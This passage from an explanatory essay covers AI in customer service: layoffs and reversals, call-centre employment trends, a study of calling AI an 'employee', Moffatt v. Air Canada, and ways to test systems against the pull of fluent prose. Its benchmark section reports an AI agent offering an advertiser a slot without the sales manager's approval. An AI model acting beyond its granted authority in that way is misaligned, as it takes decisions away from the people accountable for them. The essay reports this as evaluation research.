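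On 21 August the bank backed down and offered the 45 people a choice of staying, moving to another job in the bank or leaving. Human Resources Director's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank also apologised to the employees and told Information Age that it had been wrong to decide the jobs were no longer needed. It did not say that the voice bot had given wrong answers, so the reversal is evidence of a bad staffing decision and only weak evidence of a bad system.

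### An assistant for human agents

A company can also use AI to help its agents instead of replacing them. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes 2023 research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer support agents by 14 per cent on average. With that increase, the same work would take about 12 per cent fewer hours (1 − 1/1.14).

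With this arrangement, the company does not have to decide in advance which contacts the system can handle alone. The human agent can ignore a bad suggestion and can still authorise a refund or an exception. The saving is much smaller than Klarna's assistant seemed to offer, though today's systems could probably save more. But the 14 per cent measures the productivity of people and software working together, so managers can't reliably use it to predict how well the software would do alone.

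### Cutting jobs in anticipation

In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (*Harvard Business Review*), Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) conclude from a survey of executives that some employers are cutting jobs because of what AI might soon be able to do, before it can do the work. Forecasters have often expected too little of AI, so these executives may well be right about what is coming. But a company that cuts its claims staff in January because it expects a capable system in December still needs people to settle claims in the meantime.

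Of the companies surveyed by the research firm Gartner, 80 per cent reported reducing their workforce, but the reductions were not correlated with a higher return on investment (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*). If companies mostly cut jobs that AI was already doing well, those that cut should have seen better returns. However, struggling companies may cut more jobs and also earn less, which could hide a real benefit.

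Layoffs can also make a good system less useful. An article in Fortune (2026) describes research that combined millions of employees' job reviews with companies' financial results and announcements of layoffs and AI investments. The researchers found that job cuts worsen employees' feelings about AI, and that these feelings are among the strongest predictors of how productive a firm is when it uses AI. An agent who expects the system to take her job has little reason to tell its developers how she handles exceptions.

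*AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, by Hoque, Davenport and Scade, recommends starting by breaking roles into tasks and finding where AI improves performance, before setting any headcount target. It reports that early AI layoffs often exposed gaps in what the organisation knew and created new needs for human oversight, and that some employers reversed the layoffs. At the company with the missing coat, the dismissed agent may have been the only person who knew which shops lose returns.

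### How much call-centre work has disappeared

Employment in call centres has started to fall, but slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts it 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest fall was the steepest.

Chatbots are a plausible cause of the decline in call-centre employment. Revelio Labs points out that the decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office and administrative jobs. After the launch of ChatGPT, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office employment can't explain the change. Other changes specific to call centres, such as better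 self-service apps, could still account for some of it.

Customer service agents who leave their jobs rarely move up. In these middle-income countries, only 10.8 per cent of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 per cent. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The Philippines, a centre of outsourcing, has not followed the global trend. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing, though this figure includes much more than call centres. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune that AI may be making work easier to trade between countries because it makes language easier to trade. If so, AI could be reducing call-centre jobs in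 rich countries while adding some in Manila. A forecast that customer support would be "totally gone" looks much too strong so far, but eight successive falls are hard to dismiss as chance.

### Other reasons for the same decisions

Most of the known job cuts have explanations, such as cost, that don't depend on a well-spoken system having impressed executives. EMARKETER describes Klarna's AI customer service as part of its drive to cut costs before it listed its shares. TP, a large call-centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions, according to Revelio Labs, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent. A company under this sort of pressure might knowingly accept worse service. In the Australian case, the union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano,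 accused the bank of "using AI as a cover for slashing secure jobs", as quoted in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

Investors reward stories like Klarna's. In its results for the end of 2025, the company reported that revenue had grown by 104 per cent since late 2022 while headcount fell by 49 per cent, and it gave AI much of the credit. Those figures can't show how well its customer service assistant works, because many of the agents the assistant replaced were never on Klarna's payroll.

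Public counts of "AI layoffs" also mix several motives. TechTarget (2026) cites a tally of more than 127,000 job losses at technology companies in 2026, over 97,000 of them attributed to AI. But the second number includes companies that cut jobs to pay for AI or to respond to changes in their market. The motives can also overlap within one company. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* warns that AI is becoming a popular excuse for layoffs, but also reports that AI agents in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's finance department are already displacing workers. The company's finance chief justified cutting 2,500 jobs as a way to create a "leaner, faster, and more competitive organization".

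Imitation may play a part too. Thomas Roulet, who studies organisations at the University of Cambridge, argues that fear of making the wrong move is really driving the recent job cuts, according to Briefly's *Companies are blaming AI for layoffs*. An executive with that fear may find it safest to copy competitors, since nobody will single her out if they are all wrong.

Some failed cuts were also reasonable bets. Suppose that cutting a department now saves €4 million if a system is ready in time, and costs €6 million in rehiring and lost customers if it is not. If p is the probability that the system will be ready, cutting is worthwhile on average when

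p × 4 > (1 − p) × 6

which is true when p is above 60 per cent. An executive who correctly puts it at 70 per cent should go ahead, and will still have to reverse three such decisions in ten. The reversals alone would therefore not show that she had misjudged the system. They would also cost less if she had stopped hiring instead of dismissing people, since a company can end a hiring freeze without winning anyone back.

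Researchers could test the effect of fluency directly by giving managers the same figures on solved problems, returning customers and satisfaction, along with either polished or clumsy chats, and asking how many human agents they would keep. If managers who read the polished chats kept fewer, fluency would be the cause.

The best evidence of whether fluency misled a company's executives would be the documents they read before they decided. If they knew how many customers had to come back for more help and cut the jobs anyway to save money, fluency did not mislead them. If they had seen only a demonstration and some good chats, and concluded that the system could also handle disputes, fluency probably misled them.

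Researchers could also compare different kinds of work. If fluency misleads executives, excessive job cuts should be more common in customer service than in invoice matching, even where AI systems succeed equally often and would save the same amount of money in both.

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank have explained their decisions to hand work to AI mainly in terms of cost and call volumes, and a bank can misjudge call volumes without anyone being influenced by the bot's fluency. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, provided better evidence of that influence when he offered a presentation by his AI-generated double as proof that AI could replace every job. But Klarna was preparing to sell shares, so it also had good reason to try to impress investors.

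## What changes when managers call an AI system an employee

A senior executive at a logistics company told researchers that one of its AI systems was "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets. This is an example of AI employee framing, which means presenting an AI system as a member of staff, with a name, a role or a place on the organisation chart. Another company may call the same software a tool. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied how common this framing is and whether it affects how carefully managers check the system's work. Emma Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and the other researchers work at Boston Consulting Group's BCG Henderson Institute.

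A survey covered 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, two thirds of them directors, vice-presidents or executives. Thirty-one per cent said that their organisation's leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said that AI agents appear on its organisation or work charts. A work chart can show just which tasks go where, so some of the 23 per cent may work for companies that list software in a workflow diagram without giving it a name, job title or manager.

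The 23 per cent is also a share of managers, not of companies. The practice is more common in large firms, which employ more managers. The researchers recruited participants through a commercial network of experts, not at random. Many companies describe AI as both an employee and a tool. Among managers with AI on their company's charts, 76 per cent said that the company presents AI as a tool, compared with 56 per cent of other managers.

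### Why companies do it

Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who worked on the study with Wiles, say leaders hope that giving AI a human role will make it feel less foreign to staff. Some also want to show investors and customers that the company is ambitious about AI. Neither reason requires anyone to believe the system resembles a person.

Some of the ways companies manage people may also suit AI agents. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends giving agents defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations, and keeping humans responsible for oversight. This is sensible advice for software that can act on its own, but a company can define what an agent may do and measure its error rate without calling it a colleague.

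On 9 July 2024, Sarah Franklin, chief executive of the American human resources software company Lattice, announced that it would be the first to give "digital workers" official employee records. In *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way*, Franklin (2024) wrote that they would be trained and given goals and a manager, just "as any person would be". Lattice dropped the plan three days later, after a surge of online criticism (Fortune, 2024).

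A month later, Franklin explained in HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024) that the records would have shown where a company used AI and which human was in charge of it. AI systems would have had a different colour on the chart. She said people had misunderstood her as claiming that AI is human. The mistake was easy to make because her announcement had also described AI systems as joining the workforce to "become our colleagues".

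### The experiment

About a week after the survey, Wiles and her co-authors invited the same managers to review documents. Participants had 20 minutes to get through as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget reports. The analysis included the 813 of 857 participants who passed an attention check.

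The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers randomly gave managers one of three accounts of who had drafted them:

- The manager had drafted them using an AI tool, which he or she had recently started using.
- "ALEX-3, your AI employee" had drafted them. It had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and was on the department's organisation chart.
- "Alex, your employee" had drafted them. Alex was a human who had also joined six months earlier, after a similar job at another company.

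The paper's March 2026 draft dates the fieldwork to January 2025, which appears to be a misprint. The trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), scheduled the experiment for 9 to 16 January 2026.

Across all 813 managers, calling the drafter an AI employee instead of a tool had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. To measure the quality of the reviews, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the manager flags:

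F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a budget contains 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, of which 8 are real errors. Precision is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67, recall is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.40, and F1 is 0.50. Flagging everything would give perfect recall but poor precision, and flagging only the most obvious error would give perfect precision but poor recall, so neither would produce a high F1.

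The average F1 score was 0.48 in the tool group. It was only 0.003 lower for managers who thought they were checking ALEX-3's work, and 0.001 lower for those who thought they were checking Alex's. *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an MIT summary by Krass, says that managers checked most carefully when they believed a human had done the work, but the March draft shows no such difference across the whole sample.

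### Managers whose companies already list AI on their charts

The label did seem to matter to managers who said in the survey that their company had AI agents on its charts. The table below gives the tool group's averages for these managers, before and after adding the estimated effect of the AI employee label.

| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
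| Share of errors found (recall) | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for a further review when this could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

For the last two rows, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and others.

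The researchers asked managers twice whether they wanted further review. When it was free, nearly all of them did. The second time, managers who requested a review gained three reward tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. Those who did not request one kept the tickets they had. Managers should therefore have requested a review whenever they thought they had probably missed more than half of the errors.

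News reports often leave out that these results come from a minority of the managers. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, writes that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors and were 44 per cent more likely to pass the work on for review, as if this were true of everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) also gives the 18 per cent figure without mentioning the subgroup.

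The percentages differ partly because they measure different things. In the March draft, the F1 score fell by 7 points from 44, or 16 per cent, while the share of errors found fell by 7 points from 37, or 19 per cent. The 18 per cent reported in the press is probably a version of the second figure. Requests for review rose by 22 points from the tool group's 50, which gives the 44 per cent. A revised version of the paper came out in July 2026, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which draws on it, reports the same 16 per cent fall.

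### How much weight the subgroup result can bear

The subgroup is small. If it made up about the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it contained roughly 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each of the three descriptions. The review scores come from even fewer, because 100 of the 813 managers did not submit their reviewed documents.

Some of the results are much firmer than others. The effect on requests for review differed by 25 points between companies with and without AI on their charts, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about four times in 1,000. For the review score, it would do so about three times in 100. The differences in responsibility are only marginally significant, because chance would produce them more than five times in 100.

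The public part of the registration doesn't mention comparing these two kinds of company, and the full analysis plan is not public, so it isn't clear whether the researchers planned the comparison before they saw the data. If they had looked at many subgroups and reported the most striking one, a few significant results would mean little. In the draft, Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by how often they used AI, by company size and by whether they worked in technology. None of these divisions produced the same combination of effects, which makes it less likely that the charts merely reflect company size or enthusiasm for AI.

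The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign companies to put AI on their organisation charts. They think the label affects managers only where it is believable. Managers who see software on the chart every week may take "AI employee" seriously, while those who have never seen it there may treat the term as a figure of speech. But managers with AI on their charts also held less senior jobs on average and used AI more. Some may also have learned to check an agent's work lightly because the agents they had worked with rarely made mistakes. In that case, their experience would explain the result better than the chart would.

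Another problem is that the two descriptions differed in more than the label. In the tool version, "you" had only recently started using the software and used it to draft the documents, so the manager was in effect their author. In the employee version, ALEX-3 had drafted the documents itself and had been doing such work for six months. People may check more carefully when they are signing their own work or using something new, whatever it is called. Isolating the label would require comparing ALEX-3 with an AI tool that had also produced such documents on its own for six months.

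The comparison with the human Alex partly addresses this, since he had also been a direct report for six months. In companies with AI on their organization charts, managers who thought they were checking Alex's work did at least as well as the tool group. Delegation alone therefore doesn't explain why managers there did worse with ALEX-3.

The same comparison also casts some doubt on whether managers check badly because they feel less responsible. Managers in this subgroup took about 6 points less responsibility for Alex's work than for work they had done with the tool, and 9 points less for ALEX-3's. If feeling less responsible were enough to make people careless, their reviews of Alex's work should have been somewhat worse too. But the estimates from such small groups are too uncertain to rule this explanation out.

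### Whether extra reviews are a failure

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, calls the extra requests for review "passing the buck" in an interview for *Adding AI ‘employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). He argues that they create more work for somebody else. But managers who had found 30 per cent of the errors were usually right to want a second opinion, and the experiment's rules rewarded them for requesting one.

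Wiles and colleagues also recorded how often managers made the right choice, which was to ask for help after finding few errors and not to ask after finding many. In companies with AI on their charts, the AI employee label raised the share of right choices by about 17 percentage points. These managers reviewed less well, but their requests for help better matched the quality of their reviews.

As a rough illustration, suppose a company's documents contain 100 errors and a second reviewer finds 37 per cent of whatever the first one missed. Managers who think they are using a tool find 37 errors and send half of the work to a second reviewer, who finds about 12 more. Managers who think they are supervising an AI employee find only 30 but send on 72 per cent, and the second reviewer finds about 19. Both arrangements catch about 49 errors. The second needs 22 more reviews for every 100 pieces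 of work, which supports Kropp's point about extra work, but the final documents are no worse.

In both cases, about half of the errors remain. Finding out why its managers overlook most of the errors in a document would help a company much more than dropping the name ALEX-3. The 20-minute limit may have been one reason, though busy managers often have even less time.

### Willingness to adopt AI

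Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more eager to adopt AI tools, learn to work with them or invest in them than those who read about a tool, although many leaders hope the label will have that effect. About 90 per cent of the tool group already wanted to adopt AI, which left little room for improvement and weakens this evidence. A human name might have more effect on reluctant employees, but the experiment included few of them.

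The "employee" label made managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee. In the tool group, 58 per cent said they would be comfortable, and the label raised this by 11 points. A company that plans to put agents under human supervisors might value this comfort, although managers who are comfortable with an AI subordinate are not necessarily good at checking its work.

The evidence is mixed on whether calling an AI system an employee worries staff. Rogelberg reports that participants in the AI employee group were 7 per cent more concerned about losing their jobs to AI and had 10 per cent less trust in how their company would use it. In the March draft, however, the label had no significant effect on concern about job security.

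The survey, unlike the experiment, found that managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate worried more about their jobs and trusted the company's plans less. They were also more optimistic about AI and keener to use it. These are correlations, and companies that call AI a teammate may also have the most ambitious plans to automate. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the organisation chart makes people feel easy to replace.

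### Felt and enforceable responsibility

The person who feels responsible for a mistake may not be the one who has to answer for it. Managers reported felt responsibility when they divided up their 100 points. Enforceable responsibility lies with whoever an employer can discipline or a court can order to pay. Wiles and colleagues call the gap between the two an "accountability wedge".

With a human subordinate, the gap is usually small. If Alex makes careless mistakes in a budget, the manager can assign some of the blame to Alex, who may lose a bonus or the job. Alex knows this and has a reason to be careful. If the manager assigns 27 points of responsibility to ALEX-3, nobody can collect them. The company can reconfigure the software or cancel the contract, but neither is a punishment that ALEX-3 would have tried to avoid by checking its figures. (Developers can train a model to make fewer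 errors, but that happens whether or not the manager blames it.)

Managers can nonetheless talk as if blaming the software settles the matter. One told the researchers that nobody would give an AI a poor performance review, but that a mistake is still "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass relates that staff at another company, which calls its agent Kevin, ask why Kevin made a mistake. That question can be useful if it leads someone to check the agent's instructions and data, but it's harmful if staff accept an explanation that would only suit a person, such as having a bad day.

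Wiles compares calling an AI system an employee to naming a spreadsheet. She told HCAMag that people who find an error in a spreadsheet normally think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe Steve made it. She also suggests that managers assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. If so, managers are relying on the people who bought the system, who may be relying on managers to catch its mistakes.

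The gap does not depend on a human name. Managers in companies with AI on their organisation charts assigned 19 per cent of the responsibility to the AI when they thought it was a tool, and calling it an employee raised this to 27 per cent. It also seems wrong to expect managers to take all the blame. If executives give one person 400 letters a day to approve, they bear much of the responsibility for the errors. In the experiment, however, managers assigned very little to their leaders. In companies with AI on their charts, managers assigned them about 8 per cent when the AI was a tool and 5 per cent when it was ALEX-3, a difference that could be due to chance.

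Wiles and colleagues borrow a related distinction between formal and real authority from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to approve a decision, and real authority is effective control over it, which tends to go to whoever has the information. If a manager signs every budget ALEX-3 drafts without opening the accounts, she still has formal authority, but the software's output effectively determines the budget.

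### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can also try to pass responsibility to its software in a legal dispute. The best-known attempt is described in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the family. Its chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued.

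This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied within days, and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused to pay.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that "in effect" the airline was presenting the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", which would be responsible for its own mistakes. Business Law Today presents this as the airline's own argument, but the words "in effect" show that it was Rivers's interpretation, and Air Canada may never have claimed outright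 that its chatbot was a legal person.

Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a fixed page or in a chat. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another and should not have to check one against the other.

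The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. These conditions all concern the airline and its customer, so Rivers did not need to decide whether the chatbot understood the policy or could be at fault. Air Canada provided no information about what kind of system the chatbot was.

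Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, and the tribunal calculated that the price should have been $979.48. It awarded the difference of $650.88 in Canadian dollars, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Calling the chatbot an employee would probably not have spared Air Canada the payment, because employers in common-law countries are generally liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

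*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision, so it does not bind other courts, and it is famous more for the airline's argument than for any new rule. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) wrote that it reaffirmed a well-established principle about the responsibility of organisations. A company that gives its chatbot a name and a job title should still expect a court to treat the chatbot's mistakes as the company's.

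The tribunal had to decide only whether Air Canada owed Moffatt money, not who at the airline should have noticed that the chatbot contradicted the website or who had the authority to correct it. Courts will rarely settle such questions within a company, so staff can go on blaming the chatbot long after the company has paid compensation.

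## How to test a system so that fluency does not decide

Air Canada could have found its chatbot's mistake before Jake Moffatt did, by asking the chatbot a few hundred questions about fares and comparing the replies with the airline's own rules. A company can test a system the same way before buying it. The hard part is keeping well-written replies from swaying the people who judge them.

### The task and the cost of each error

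*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform. Whether a system is "good at insurance" is too vague to test. For the insurer that sends 400 claims letters a day, the task might be to decide from the policy and the claim file whether an exclusion applies, cite the right clause and state the right amount. A specialist can check all three against the file.

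The insurer also needs to estimate what each kind of error costs, because the share of correct answers can mislead. If 50 claims in 1,000 deserve refusal, a system that pays every claim is right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of those 50. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals*, written for public buyers, advises looking at precision and recall too, since improving one can reduce the other.

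Suppose one system refuses 80 of the 1,000 claims, 45 of them rightly, and a second refuses 40, 36 of them rightly. The first makes 40 errors (35 wrongful refusals and 5 wrongful payments), and the second makes 18 (4 wrongful refusals and 14 wrongful payments). If a wrongful refusal costs €500 and a wrongful payment €1,000, the first system's errors cost €22,500 and the second's cost €16,000. If a wrongful payment costs €5,000 instead, the first system's errors cost €42,500 and the second's cost €72,000, so the first system costs less although it makes more than twice as many errors.

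### The choice of cases

Test cases should come from the firm's own past work, since a supplier's examples or a director's favourite questions may be easier than the job. US federal agencies already have to use their own data when they evaluate a system independently. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), adds that the data should resemble what the system will process in use and that the supplier should have no access to them. A supplier that has seen the cases can tune its system to them.

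Random selection protects against picking easy cases, but it produces few rare ones. If one claim in 100 concerns an empty building, 300 random claims will include about three of them. The insurer can draw extra cases of the rare kinds and weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose it tests 200 simple claims and 100 complicated ones, and the system gets 2 of the simple claims and 20 of the complicated ones wrong. The raw error rate is 7.3 per cent (22 ÷ 300), but if 85 per cent of the insurer's real claims are simple, the weighted rate is 3.85 per cent.

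The firm's past decisions are sometimes wrong, so they can't serve as the answer key. Two claims specialists should agree on the right result for each case before they see any of the system's letters. Otherwise they may accept a letter's conclusion because it is persuasively written.

### What a run of correct answers can show

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that n answers in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, statisticians reject any error rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that survives:

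highest compatible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Correct answers in a row | Highest compatible error rate | Faulty letters a day, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 253 |
| 20 | 14% | 56 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 19 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4 |

For error-free runs of 20 or more answers, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation of the upper limit on the error rate. The true rate may be far lower. A director who has read three faultless letters can't yet rule out that the system gets most letters wrong. A single error doesn't invalidate a longer test, since one error in 300 answers raises the limit only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

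The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample of the work the system will do, that its error rate stays the same, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The insurer would therefore learn much less from 300 letters about the same storm than from 300 unrelated ones. The formula also assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker misses half of them, 300 apparently faultless answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 2 per cent, rather than 1.

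A system can also give different answers to the same case on different days. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 100 everyday office tasks in simulated organisations, where other AI agents played the colleagues, and ran each task three times. The best agent, Astra 6.2, succeeded at least once on 84 per cent of the tasks but all three times on only 50 per cent. When it had to reschedule a television programme, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot without the sales manager's approval in two of the three runs.

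The agent's average success rate on a single run was 68.2 per cent. If every task had been equally hard, it should have succeeded at least once on 97 per cent of them and every time on 32 per cent. The actual figures are closer together, so the agent did some tasks reliably and failed others repeatedly. A buyer can therefore learn a lot by testing each kind of work separately and running each case several times. The success rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development.

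### The scoring rule and the hidden source

The firm should write down what counts as an error before anyone reads an answer. Otherwise, a reader who liked a clear, courteous letter can easily dismiss a citation of the wrong clause as a detail. The tasks in CoworkerBench came with 566 fixed checks, each for something the agent had to do or avoid. When Barres and colleagues had five AI models grade the runs without these checks, four missed more than half of the failures. Human specialists might do better, but the crowd workers who found the fewest errors in the most assertive answers also had no list.

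The researchers also tested the checks by running them on a correct workday, which had to pass, and on about seven deliberately faulty ones per task, which had to fail. An insurer can do something similar by adding 20 letters with known errors to the pile its specialists review. If they catch 18, they are probably also missing about a tenth of the real errors.

The specialists also shouldn't know who or what produced an answer. The insurer can have the system fill in a short form with the decision, the clause and the amount, and have clerks' answers entered in the same form. The specialists then don't see the length, tone and layout that raise confidence in an answer whether or not it is right. Telling them to ignore style is a weaker safeguard, because people can't easily tell how much it has affected them.

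Customers will read the letters, not the forms, so the prose still matters. A separate group can score it without judging whether the decisions are correct. The insurer should also check that each letter matches its form, because a system could choose the right clause and then explain a different one.

### Comparison with the present arrangement

The firm's clerks should do the test too, with their answers mixed in among the system's. Without their results, a manager may be alarmed by a system's error rate of 3 per cent when the clerks make errors in 6 per cent of the same cases. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the simulated workdays, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, such as keeping a confidence. A manager who saw only the agents' failures could have concluded that people would have avoided them.

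The comparison should also include ordinary software. One question in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* is whether a rule-based program would give comparable results. For telling customers when a payment is due, a database lookup may be cheaper than a language model and easier to check.

A system's general reputation is a poor substitute for these comparisons. Across the models in CoworkerBench, a broad index of capability correlated strongly with how often they passed most of the checks (0.87), but only weakly with how often they kept confidences (0.30). A hospital or law firm that chose the model with the highest overall score would learn little about how well it keeps confidences, which may be what the organization cares about most.

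### When the clumsier system is the better purchase

Suppose the insurer's 400 letters a day come to 100,000 a year, and it has tested two systems. The polished one makes an error in 5 per cent of letters and the plain one in 2 per cent, but the plain one's licence costs more and a clerk has to spend a minute tidying each of its letters, which costs €0.60. An error costs €40 on average.

| Yearly cost | Polished system | Plain system |
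|---|---|---|
| Licence | €60,000 | €80,000 |
| Tidying | €0 | €60,000 |
| Errors | €200,000 (5,000 × €40) | €80,000 (2,000 × €40) |
| Total | €260,000 | €220,000 |

The plain system is €40,000 cheaper. Apart from errors, it costs €0.80 more per letter, so it is the better purchase when

(0.05 − 0.02) × cost of an error > €0.80

which is true when an error costs more than about €27. For letters that merely confirm the arrival of a form, where an error might cost €5, the insurer should buy the polished system. It could also have a second model tidy the plain system's letters for very little money, but it would have to test the two together, because the second model might change a clause while improving a sentence.

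The insurer should also check whether chance could explain the difference. In 300 letters from each system, it would expect about 15 errors from the polished one and 6 from the plain one. Chance typically moves such a gap by four or five errors in either direction, so a gap of nine is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the plain system is more accurate. With only 20 letters from each, the insurer would expect about one error from the polished system and none from the plain one, and would learn almost nothing about which was better.

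### Introducing the system in stages

Even a good test uses past cases, so the insurer can introduce the system in stages. It can first let the system draft letters while clerks still make the decisions, then let it send the simple ones, and widen its work only when the measured error rate stays below a limit set in advance. A specialist who checks 20 random letters a day will have checked 300 after three working weeks. The count has to start again when the supplier replaces the underlying model. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before installing a new version and to restore the old one if the new one falls short. It also advises deciding in advance when to retire a system.

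The staff who work with the system should see these results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer difficult two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers secretly instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent.

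People's trust in the assistant was high from the start and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people often get wrong, and the conversations were few and short, so experienced clerks might notice a bad system sooner. But a clerk who never hears what happened to a claim is in much the same position as the people who got no feedback.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

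Other remedies try to change how the system looks or how people think about it. A good remedy has to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of its right decisions that they reject. Making people suspicious of everything would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the mathematical model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who underrate an AI system give it less work that it would do badly, but they also lose gains it could have brought.

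The evidence conflicts on whether **removing human-like cues** helps people judge a system's competence. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, some of whom used a chatbot with a more human-like design and manner. They rated it as more human-like, but not as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. Removing the cues may therefore do little to correct an inflated view of a system's competence. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, however, the black-box description made full adoption less common. It also lowered expectations, so it might have caused under-use of a better system.

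**Showing uncertainty and evidence.** Well-placed expressions of doubt help people judge answers. A numerical confidence score can also help, even if it is badly calibrated, as long as people find out which answers were right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was correct. They improved with practice, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses with an AI that gave confidence scores than with one that didn't.

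Links to sources can help readers find wrong answers, but according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), they can also raise trust when the source barely supports the claim. The same article mentions "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first. This can reduce over-reliance but takes more effort. Doing it for all 400 letters would use up much of the time the system saves a clerk, so it best suits high-stakes decisions.

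*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports one of the few remedies that reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance. An AI assistant helping people with test questions gave reasons for its answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. Under-reliance fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent among people with low trust, and over-reliance fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent among those with high trust. Both mistakes remained common, and a commercial product would need a way to estimate how much each user trusted it.

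**Teaching people how models work** can change their behaviour, but not always in the expected direction. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes work by Chiang and Yin in which training led people to rely on a model when it did well and hold back when its output was doubtful. It also notes that people who know more about AI tend to trust a system less when they can't see how it works, which could lead them to reject a good one.

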